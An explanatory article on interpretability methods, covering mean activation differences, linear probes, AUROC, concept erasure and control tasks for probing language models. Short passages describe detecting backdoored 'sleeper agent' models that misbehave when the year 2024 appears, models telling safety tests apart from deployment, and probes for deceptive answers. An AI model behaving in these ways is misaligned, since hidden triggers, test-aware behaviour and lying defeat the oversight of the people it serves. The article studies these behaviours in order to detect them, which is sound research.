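# What group-level differences in activations and probe accuracy reveal about the internal representations of learned models

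## What is compared when two groups of activations or two probe scores are set side by side?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. The vector of numbers computed at a given layer and input position is called an *activation*. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs fit the training data. The activations are a by-product of this process, so no engineer chooses them and they come without labels. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, want to know what the activations represent.

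Two of the simplest tools for studying a model's internal representations work by comparing groups. Researchers can average the activations under two conditions and subtract one average from the other. They can also train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict some property from the activations, then compare its score between conditions. A *condition* is one side of the comparison, which can be a kind of input, a prompt, a stage of training or a whole model.

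### A worked example

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector. From then on every token position carries a running vector, the *residual stream*, which each layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

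$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its output but before the MLP adds its own. Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. The activation at layer 20 is therefore the starting vector plus everything that twenty layers have added.

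One property a researcher might look for is the truth of a sentence. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used 1,594 sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", one true and one false for each city, from a dataset that Marks and Tegmark (2023) built for *The Geometry of Truth*. They ran these through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. At every layer they kept only each sentence's activation at the closing full stop, since attention can bring information from the whole sentence to that position. The data at each layer thus form a table of 1,594 rows and 4,096 columns, with a true/false label for each row.

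One can average the 797 true rows, average the 797 false rows and subtract. The result is the *mean activation difference*, itself a vector of 4,096 numbers. Poulis and colleagues instead trained a *linear probe* on 1,116 of the sentences and kept 478 for testing. Their probe subtracts the training average $\mu$ from an activation $h$ and computes

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h-\mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

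where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training the probe adjusts the 4,096 weights in $w$ and nothing else; the language model stays fixed. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe classes a sentence as true when its activation lies on the side of the average towards which $w$ points. The two procedures are close relatives, and Marks and Tegmark simply use the mean activation difference as $w$ in one of their probes.

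Probes are commonly scored by accuracy or by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Accuracy is the share of held-out sentences whose scores fall on the correct side of a cut-off, usually 0.5. AUROC uses no cut-off. It is the chance that the probe gives a randomly drawn true sentence a higher score than a randomly drawn false one. Suppose two true sentences score 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.55. All four scores are above 0.5, so the probe labels every sentence true and its accuracy is 50%. But the true sentence scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

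An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and a lower value means the ranking is reversed. The probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on the city sentences separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 at layers 4 to 10. They still separated the two groups, but they ranked nearly every false sentence above nearly every true one. Flipping the sign of $w$ would have raised the AUROC to nearly 1.

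### What the groups are

The city example compares *one model on two kinds of input*, with 797 sentences in each group. Variation within a group comes from differences between sentences. A larger dataset would give a more precise average for this network, but it would still cover only one network. Poulis and colleagues also ran the same sentences both alone and after the question "Is the following correct?", so that the two groups differed in prompt rather than content.

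Safety researchers use this design to look for behaviour that a model does not normally show. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and others on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, such as the year 2024 instead of 2023. The experimenters averaged activations over a few prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average for "no". They used the difference as a direction for scoring other prompts, and the scores separated prompts with the trigger from those without it at an AUROC above 99%. The comparison is again between groups of prompts given to one network.

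A researcher can also compare *two models on the same input*, typically a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts it to some purpose. Both versions process the same texts. The researcher subtracts one version's activation from the other's at each position, then averages these differences to describe what has shifted. Barez and colleagues treat such work as part of *model diffing*, the study of what changed inside a model between two stages or versions.

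When the conditions being compared are models, it is easier to lose track of what the group is, because the average runs over inputs, perhaps many thousands, while there is often only one model on each side. Subtracting one average from the other also assumes that the two vectors have the same number of coordinates and that those coordinates correspond. This is a reasonable starting assumption for a model and its fine-tuned version, but two networks trained from separate random starts may arrange similar content along quite different axes. The older literature that Barez and colleagues review therefore compares such networks only up to a rotation or some other linear transformation.

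The remaining design compares *a probe's score across layers, checkpoints or models* (a checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training). In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) put probes after successive blocks of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and trained each probe to predict the picture's category. The error rate fell from 0.99 on the raw image to 0.94 after the first block and 0.31 after the sixteenth, rising slightly only once along the way. They also compared probe scores at the beginning and end of training in a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

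For truth in language models, the curve often has another shape. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), the accuracy of true/false probes peaks in the middle layers of every model tested. The difference may arise because the image probes predicted the same category that the network was being trained to output, while the truth probes predict a different property from the next token, which is what a language model outputs. Researchers also use the curve to choose a layer. For example, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) detects a behaviour at the layer where the probe has the best AUROC in cross-validation, a procedure that repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest.

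Each point on such a curve summarizes a whole test set in one number. When the comparison is across layers, all the points come from the same network and the same inputs, and when it is across checkpoints, they come from one training run. When it is across models, the models themselves are the group. Marks and Tegmark compared three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and found that probes generalized better to new kinds of sentences in the larger models.

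A score also depends on whether the researcher trains the probe once and uses it in every condition (a *frozen* probe) or trains a new one for each (a *refitted* probe). Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sentences that count cities in a list of two, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". On sentences with a list of five cities, this frozen probe reached an AUROC of 0.57, hardly better than guessing, while a probe refitted on the five-city sentences reached 0.82. Both scores come from the same model and the same kind of sentence, so to interpret a low score, a reader needs to know whether the probe was frozen or refitted.

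### Where the practice came from

Probing developed in language research and computer vision at about the same time. According to *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) critical review of the method, perhaps the first studies of this kind appeared in 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Other groups soon tested whether a classifier could recover properties such as the tense of the main verb from vectors for whole sentences. They used probes because the new neural systems worked well but nobody could say what the vectors contained, and a probe offered a finer measurement than performance on the system's own task.

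In Belinkov's formal account, an original model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output, and a probe $g$ maps the intermediate representation $f_\ell(x)$ to a property $z$. The probe's score depends on $f$ and its training data, and on $g$ and the labelled data used to train and test it.

In vision, Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes as a way to take measurements at many places in a network without disturbing it. Their probes did better at deeper layers, even though each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's output, so information about the picture cannot increase with depth. This is possible because a linear probe's accuracy depends on how information is arranged as well as on whether it is present. They illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion. The raw bytes of the image file contain all the information in the picture, but a person who needs to spot the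 lion in time can only use the picture. A property is therefore *decodable* relative to a stated class of probe, here a linear one, if a probe of that class can recover it from the activations, whether or not the network uses it.

Neuroscientists made very similar comparisons with brain scans well before this. Guassi Moreira and Silvers (2025), in *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, trace the decoding of scans to a study of how people perceive faces, houses and other objects. A scanner recorded activity in voxels, small cubes of tissue, and the experimenters divided each person's recordings into two halves. The voxel pattern for faces in one half resembled the pattern for faces in the other half more than it resembled the pattern for houses, so the experimenters could predict what the person had been looking at. Present-day studies train a classifier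 for each person, average the accuracies over all participants and test the average against chance. The participants form the group, much as networks do when researchers compare models. Guassi Moreira and Silvers warn that two people with the same decoding accuracy need not have similar patterns of activity. The same caution applies to networks, which can have the same AUROC without sharing a direction.

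### What people conclude from such comparisons

The same average or score can serve as evidence for claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that *the conditions differ*, which only describes the measurements. For example, true and false sentences have different average activations, or a probe scores higher at layer 15 than at layer 5.

The next claim, that *the property is decodable*, adds that a probe can classify new cases. Early papers often took a probe's success or failure as evidence of whether a network stores the property. Belinkov quotes Conneau and colleagues as saying that a successful classifier "means that the pre-trained encoder is storing readable tense information". Adi and colleagues took the lack of a working classifier to mean that the sentence vector does not encode a property, or at least not in a useful way.

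A claim that *the network uses the property* is causal. It means that the output would change if this part of the activation were different. Belinkov reports that Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema preferred linear probes partly because a more complex classifier might pick out features the network doesn't rely on. Marks and Tegmark tried to establish use directly with an *intervention*, a change to the activations during a run. They shifted the activations of false statements along the probe's direction and observed whether the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

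The claim that *a named mechanism computes the property* is stronger still. Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" for the organisation of activations, units of representation and transformations that together produce a behaviour. Naming one therefore means saying which parts of the network do what, and in which order. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give a small-scale example in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts. With longer training, it learned to separate true from false along a linear direction, which improved its prediction of later tokens. They present this as one way a truth direction can arise, and support it with experiments on pretrained language models.

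Finally, some conclusions hold that the network has the wrong kind of representation where a representation of the property should be. The full title of *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) states that truthfulness representations "rely on superficial resemblance". Similarly, Marks and Tegmark argue that small models represent surface characteristics of a sentence, such as the presence of the word "eighty" in a comparison of two numbers, while large models represent something more abstract that may deserve to be called truth. Such a claim needs a standard for what a sound representation of truth would be and a way to tell a weak version of it from a substitute, but it need not identify a mechanism.

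## What does an average difference in activations measure?

Write $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for the average activations in the two conditions, so that the mean activation difference is

$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

The direction of $\delta$ is the way the average activation moves when the condition changes. A probe can use $\delta$ as its weights, with a cut-off halfway between the scores of the two averages. Marks and Tegmark call this a *mass-mean probe*, and other papers call it a difference-in-means probe. It needs no training beyond computing the two averages. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used it to examine whether Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct distinguishes a safety test from ordinary use. They subtracted average activations in deployment contexts from those in testing contexts, and the direction they chose for their later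 experiments separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.816.

The length of $\delta$ means little unless it is compared with the spread within each group. Doubling every activation doubles $\delta$ but doesn't change how much the groups overlap. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so its scale can change with depth. A longer $\delta$ at layer 30 than at layer 10 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the groups are better separated.

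### Equal means and linear probes

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved a theorem that ties $\delta$ to linear probes. It compares linear predictors, which output $b + w \cdot h$, with constant predictors, which ignore the activation and give every input the same score $b$. It measures both by their expected loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions, and covers every loss $L$ that is convex in the prediction, including the logistic loss that researchers usually minimise when they train a probe. For a label $z$ with two values,

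$$\mu_1 = \mu_0 \iff \inf_{w,b}\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(b + w\cdot h,\, z)\big] = \inf_{b}\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(b, z)\big] \ \text{ for every convex } L$$

In words, no linear predictor beats the best constant exactly when the two classes have the same mean activation.

If two classes have the same mean and the loss is convex, no linear predictor can have a lower average loss than the best constant predictor. By Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class mean. Because the two means are equal, the predictor gives them the same score, and a constant predictor that gives every input that score matches the lower bound.

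For the other direction, start from the best constant under the logistic loss and ask how the loss changes as the weights move away from zero. With class frequencies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$, the gradient with respect to $w$ is $-\pi_1\pi_0\,\delta$. If the means differ, this is not zero, and a small step along $\delta$ lowers the loss. (When the classes are equally frequent, a probe trained by gradient descent from zero weights takes its first step along exactly this direction.)

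The average activations in two conditions therefore differ exactly when some linear probe has lower expected loss than a constant prediction. A paper that reports both a mean difference and a linear probe that does better than a constant has one piece of evidence that the conditions differ.

The theorem is about averages over the whole distribution of inputs. Two finite samples from the same distribution almost always have slightly different averages, so a non-zero $\delta$ in a sample does not by itself show that the groups' true averages differ. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with editing activations to equalise the means. The guarantee holds for the data used to fit the edit but may fail on new data.

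### How accurate the best linear probe can be

The theorem answers whether a linear probe can beat a constant, but not by how much. That depends on the shape of the groups. Suppose both are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction), equally frequent, and share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. For any weights $w$, the scores of the two groups are then two bell curves whose centres lie $w^\top\delta$ apart, each with standard deviation $\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$. With the cut-off halfway between them,

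$$\text{accuracy}(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top \delta}{2\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The weights $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$ maximise this expression and give

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(\Delta/2), \qquad \Delta^2 = \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

The Mahalanobis distance $\Delta$ is the distance between the group averages, scaled by the spread of the activations in each direction. The corresponding AUROC is $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt{2})$.

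The best weights are thus the mean difference multiplied by $\Sigma^{-1}$. Marks and Tegmark define a second version of their probe that uses these weights and is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis. They also prove that logistic regression finds the same direction when the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance and the data are unlimited.

**Example (a), two correlated coordinates.** Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the group averages differ by $\delta = (1, 0)$. The mass-mean probe uses only the first coordinate, and its accuracy is $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69%. The corrected weights are proportional to $(1, -0.9)$. They keep the difference in average score at 1 but reduce the variance of the score from 1 to $1 + 0.81 - 1.62 = 0.19$, which raises $\Delta$ to about 2.29 and the accuracy to 87%.

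The second coordinate has the same distribution in both groups, so it can't distinguish them on its own. But it shares most of the first coordinate's noise, so subtracting it makes the shift easier to detect. With the same $\delta$, the best linear probe would reach 69% accuracy if the correlation were 0 and more than 99.9% if it were 0.99. A probe's accuracy can therefore rise steeply from one layer or checkpoint to the next even if the group averages don't change.

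**Example (b): many small shifts.** If two groups differ by 0.1 standard deviations on each of 1,000 independent coordinates, a probe on any one coordinate has an accuracy of $\Phi(0.05)$, or 52%. Together, the coordinates give $\Delta^2 = 1000 \times 0.1^2 = 10$ and an accuracy of 94%. A researcher who inspected them one at a time would see almost no difference. With 100 such coordinates, the accuracy would be 69%, the same as with a single coordinate shifted by one standard deviation, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a difference is concentrated in one coordinate or spread across many.

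Correlation can also lower the probe's accuracy. If every pair of the 1,000 coordinates in example (b) had a correlation of 0.1, the accuracy would fall from 94% to 56%. The coordinates would tend to rise and fall together by chance, which is the same movement that separates the groups. No choice of weights could remove this chance variation without also removing the difference between the groups.

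With real activations, $\Sigma$ must be estimated from data, and there is often too little. The city sentences in the previous section supplied 1,116 training rows for 4,096 coordinates. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer rows than coordinates has no inverse, so a researcher must simplify or penalise the estimate, and different choices give different directions. Logistic regression may not recover $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ either, because, as Marks and Tegmark note, it converges to the separator with the widest margin when a hyperplane separates the training data perfectly.

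They also kept the uncorrected version, for cases where truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature varies along another that is not perpendicular to it. The best classifier then tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference from the unrelated feature, while $\delta$ stays on it. They therefore applied the correction only when test sentences came from the same dataset as the training sentences, since the correlations it exploits may not hold elsewhere.

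The two kinds of direction can perform very differently. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained several probes to detect deceptive answers from the language model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The average AUROC was 0.41 for the mass-mean probe and 0.47 for logistic regression, so neither was of much use overall. On one test set, in which the model had to persuade a user of something false about itself, logistic regression reached 0.84 at the deeper of two layers, while the mass-mean probe reached 0.44. The training and test lies came from different sources, so the Gaussian formula does not apply directly. Still, testing only the mass-mean probe would have led to the wrong conclusion that no linear direction learned from the training lies worked on that set.

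### Why a probe's weights do not show where the signal lies

A coordinate can have a large weight in a probe without holding the property. In example (a), the best probe gives the second coordinate 90% as much weight as the first, even though the second has no association with the label. Statisticians call such a coordinate a *suppressor variable* because it improves prediction by cancelling noise.

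Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) raised the problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their simplest case, one channel records a brain signal plus a distractor such as the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the distractor. The ideal classifier subtracts the second from the first, with weights $(1, -1)$, so both channels get weights of equal size. In another case, the class means are $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, and correlated noise makes the best classifier put twice as much weight on the second channel, which carries no class information, as on the first. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

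Their remedy rests on a distinction between a *filter* and a *pattern*. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from the data. A pattern describes how strongly, and with what sign, the signal appears in each channel. For a single linear probe they convert one into the other with

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h\, w}{\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot h)}$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of $a$ is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's output, divided by the variance of that output.

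In example (a), multiplying the covariance within the groups by the weights gives $1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.19$ for the first coordinate and $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$ for the second, so the pattern points along $(1, 0)$, as it should. Using the covariance of both groups combined changes only the pattern's length. In general, the best weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and multiplying them by $\Sigma$ returns $\delta$, so for an optimal linear probe, the pattern that Haufe and colleagues recover is the mean activation difference, up to scale.

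This recovery depends on the probe being close to optimal. Applying the same multiplication to the 69% probe, whose weights are $(1, 0)$, gives $(1, 0.9)$. The transformation makes the second coordinate look informative because that coordinate varies with the probe's output through the shared noise. A researcher who has both groups can avoid this risk by computing $\delta$ directly.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out the general case in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. If the two coordinates have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the best probe's second weight is $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times its first, which can be arbitrarily large when $s_2$ is small. Most of the popular methods they tested for explaining a classifier's decisions on this problem assigned importance to the suppressor, but the transformation of Haufe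 and colleagues assigned it none.

Whether the other methods are mistaken depends partly on what "important" means. Under Wilming and colleagues' tentative definition, an important feature must be statistically associated with the label. Someone who wants to know which coordinates the probe needs would be right to include the suppressor, because accuracy drops from 87% to 69% without it. The mistake is to infer that a coordinate represents the property because the probe needs it.

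The same caution applies when researchers compare probe directions between conditions. Suppose the averages in example (a) still differ by $(1, 0)$ in a second condition, but the correlation is $-0.9$. The best weights are then $(1, 0.9)$ instead of $(1, -0.9)$. The cosine between these two vectors is about 0.10, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The two probes look almost unrelated, although the difference in averages is the same in both conditions and only the noise has changed. A low cosine between refitted probes is therefore weak evidence that a property has moved to a new direction, unless the mean difference has also changed direction.

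The distinction between $w$ and $\delta$ also matters when erasing a property from activations. In example (a), removing the component along $\delta$ from every activation leaves only the second coordinate, and the accuracy of a new linear probe falls to 50%. Removing the component along the best probe's weights instead leaves a difference between the means, and a new probe still reaches about 60%. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, removes the component along a probe's weights and has to repeat this step many times. When Belrose and colleagues used it to erase parts of speech from BERT, a language model, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. Their own method equalises the class means directly and removed 17 dimensions.

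### What equal means can hide

Suppose that, on a single coordinate, half the members of class A have the value $+1$ and half have $-1$, while every member of class B has the value 0. Both averages are 0, so $\delta = 0$ and no linear predictor beats a constant in expected loss, but the rule "class A if the value is not 0" makes no errors.

A network can easily extract the missing information. If one MLP unit passes on positive values and another passes on the size of negative values, their sum is the absolute value, which is 1 for class A and 0 for class B. One layer later, the classes would differ in their means and a linear probe would separate them perfectly. A $\delta$ that first appears at some layer may therefore reflect only a rearrangement of existing information, as in Alain and Bengio's image classifier.

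Whether a concept is decodable depends on the class of probe, so *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) defines the absence of decodability relative to a particular family of classifiers. A representation *guards* a concept against that family if no classifier in it can predict the concept from the representation.

The example also shows why the theorem is limited to expected loss. A linear score with its cut-off at 0.5 classifies all of class B and half of class A correctly, which is 75% accuracy with equal class sizes, even though the means are equal. He and colleagues observe that AUROC can also exceed chance when the means are equal. If a quarter of class A has the value $+3$ and the rest $-1$, its average is still 0, but a score that flips the sign ranks a random member of class A above a random member of class B 75% of the time. Training a probe to minimise the logistic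 loss would not produce this score, because a constant score gives the lowest loss on the training data.

Equal averages can also result from two differences that cancel. In the chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied, patients with a collapsed lung are more likely to have a chest tube. Suppose that 80% of patients with a tube have the diagnosis, compared with 20% of those without. Suppose also that the diagnosis raises some coordinate by 1, and that a tube lowers it by 0.6 among patients with the same diagnosis. The average is then $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$ with a tube and $0.2$ without, so the mean difference for tubes is zero even though a tube lowers the coordinate for every patient.

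He et al. prove that this situation is unavoidable in erasure. If two labels are associated, equalising the overall means for one must either destroy the linear signal for the other or leave a linear difference within that other label's groups. They used *LEACE* to equalise the overall means on real X-ray embeddings (the vectors an image model produces). An attacker who tried to detect chest tubes across all patients then did worse than one who knew only the diagnosis, but tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

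### When a few coordinates or tokens dominate

Each number affects an average in proportion to its size, and training doesn't keep the coordinates on a common scale. Marks and Tegmark found a related problem when plotting activations along the directions of greatest variance. LLaMA-13B represented the gap between one and ten as much larger than the gap between fifty and sixty, so the size of the numbers dominated the plot when comparisons included small numbers. They therefore used only numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. When they read activations at the last word of a sentence instead of the closing full stop, the plots sometimes grouped sentences by that word, such as all those ending in "China", whether they were true or false.

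A single large coordinate can similarly distort a mean difference. Suppose there are 4,096 independent coordinates, one with a standard deviation of 100 and the rest with a standard deviation of 1, and each shifts by 0.1 of its own standard deviation. The large coordinate shifts by 10 and the others by 0.1, so it accounts for 71% of the squared length of $\delta$. The mass-mean probe's output therefore depends almost entirely on that coordinate, and its accuracy is 53%. The corrected probe, which divides each shift by the variance of its coordinate, has an accuracy above 99.9%.

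Comparisons between directions have the same problem. If the mean differences for two unrelated properties both include this shift of 10 and have nothing else in common, their cosine is still 0.71, which a reader might mistake for a shared representation. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before averaging, or leaving out the largest coordinate, reduces the cosine to almost zero. Neither step shows whether the large coordinate affects the network's output.

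The same problem arises when a researcher averages over token positions. Nguyen and colleagues scored a prompt by taking the dot product at every token and averaging the results. Suppose the opening token of every prompt scored 50 and all the other tokens averaged 0. A prompt of 20 tokens would then score 2.5 and one of 100 tokens 0.5, although the two differ only in length. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classed as deployment tended to be slightly shorter. On their main test set, length alone gave an AUROC of 0.584, far below the probe's 0.816, so length can explain only part of that result. A few unusual inputs can also shift a group's average. Recomputing $\delta$ without the largest coordinates, or without the opening token, takes seconds once the activations are stored. If the difference disappears under either change, it depended on those coordinates or that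 token and was not spread across the group's activations.

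## How well does a probe do on a network that has learned nothing?

Belinkov gives the example of a probe that classifies 87.8% of its test cases correctly, and asks whether that score is high or low. The answer depends on the baseline. Many papers compare a probe with guessing, or with always choosing the most common label. Both baselines are easy to beat even when the network has learned nothing, because the input already carries information about the property and the probe itself may be trained on thousands of labelled examples.

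Film reviews show how the input alone can separate two groups. A network with random weights still gives every word its own vector, and it gives the same word the same vector each time. If a researcher averages the vectors in each review before any layer has acted on them, the mean difference between positive and negative reviews is

$$\delta = \sum_v \big(f_1(v) - f_0(v)\big)\, e_v$$

where $f_1(v)$ and $f_0(v)$ are the average shares of the word $v$ in positive and negative reviews, and $e_v$ is its vector. (The formula leaves out the signal for word order that transformers add.) "Terrible" is commoner in negative reviews, so its random vector contributes to $\delta$. Unless the contributions happen to cancel exactly, $\delta$ is not zero, and some linear probe therefore has a lower expected loss than a constant. All the network has contributed is a way to tell words apart.

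### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to measure how much of a probe's score could come from the probe's own learning. They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or adjective.

Alongside the real task, they set a *control task*. For every word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 tags at random, in proportion to how often each tag occurs in the real data, and used it wherever that word appeared. If they drew the adverb tag for "dog", every "dog" in the training and test sentences was labelled an adverb. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word from its activation and remembering its tag. On words missing from the training data, it can only guess.

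Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results in percentage points, and rounding causes small discrepancies. The probes with hidden layers are small neural networks with 1,000 units per layer unless the table gives another number.

| Activations | Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
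|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained recurrent layers | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 20 on the control task. The extra accuracy on the real task may therefore reflect only the more powerful probe, not anything further about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which is commonly used to reduce overfitting by switching off random units during training, did not reliably help. Even the linear probe memorised enough arbitrary tags to score 71.2%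 on the control task.

The choice of measure also changes which layer ranks higher, since layer 1 has higher accuracy but layer 2 has higher selectivity. Layer 2's accuracy is barely better than that of untrained recurrent layers. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity strongly predicts part of speech and is easier to read from layer 1 and the untrained layers. A probe on layer 2 reaches similar accuracy while relying less on word identity, so they infer that it relies more on something that training produced. Accuracy separated the networks more clearly on a task that depends more on context, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends. A probe scored 79.9% on the untrained layers and 89.7% on ELMo's layer 1.

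Selectivity only measures what a probe could memorise, so the 71.2% on random tags doesn't show how much of the 97.2% on real tags depends on word identity. Belinkov points out that control tasks are also hard to apply to properties of whole sentences. If each sentence about a city received its own random truth label, no probe could predict the labels of new sentences, so every probe would score near 50% on the control task. A researcher could instead give each city a random label and test on new sentences about the same cities, but this would only measure how well the probe remembers cities.

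### Can a layer add information?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the idea of restraining the probe at all. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing the activation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the property $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

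Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The average logarithmic loss $H_q(T \mid R)$ of any probe $q$ is at least $H(T \mid R)$, so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, a researcher should always use the best probe available, and it makes no sense to ask whether the probe found linguistic structure or merely learned the task.

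In the same framework, as in Alain and Bengio's image classifier, processing cannot add information about the input. The activation $R$ therefore holds no more information about the parts of speech $T$ than the sentence $S$ does. This is the *data-processing inequality*, $I(T;R) \leq I(T;S)$. If no two sentences produce the same activation, a mild assumption for vectors of real numbers, one could in principle recover the sentence from the activation, and the two quantities are equal. BERT's activations then hold exactly as much information about parts of speech as the text does. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it applies equally to a network with random weights that keeps different sentences apart, and a perfect probe with unlimited data would score the same on both networks.

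Pimentel and colleagues therefore doubt that probing in this sense reveals much about a network. They suggest measuring how much more a probe learns from a word's activation in context than from the word alone. For parts of speech, they estimated that BERT's activations provided more information than the word alone in only five of eleven languages. For the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's activations provided more in all eleven, but by at most 12%. They conclude that most words are not very ambiguous in their part of speech, which makes the task a poor test of a network that processes whole sentences.

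Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that randomising the labels and randomising the representation are equivalent ways to control a probe. The deeper disagreement is over whether a probe should measure the total information in a representation or how easily a limited learner can extract it.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, chose to measure ease. They imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, that Bob has only the activations, and that Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In their *online code*, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first $t_1$ labels without any model. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. With $K$ possible labels, $n$ examples and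 block boundaries $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are activations and labels, and $\theta_i$ are the weights of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing to send, so a property that a probe picks up from few examples has a short code.

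For example, take 1,000 sentences, each labeled true or false. Suppose a probe on one layer guesses for the first 10 examples and then gives every correct label a probability of 0.99, while a probe on another layer guesses for the first 500 before doing the same. Each label takes one bit to encode while the probe is guessing and about 0.0145 bits afterward. The totals are about 24 bits and 507 bits, although both probes end up equally accurate.

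Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a probe that has two hidden layers. On layer 1, its accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, while the code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. The gap between real and random tags that appears in a linear probe's accuracy therefore also appears in a large probe's code length, without any tuning of the probe's size. On the word vectors below layer 1, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the real tags still had the shorter code, at 173 kilobits against 302. Code length ranks the layers differently from selectivity. Real tags took 96 kilobits on layer 1 and 115 on layer 2, so layer 1 is better by code length, as it is by accuracy.

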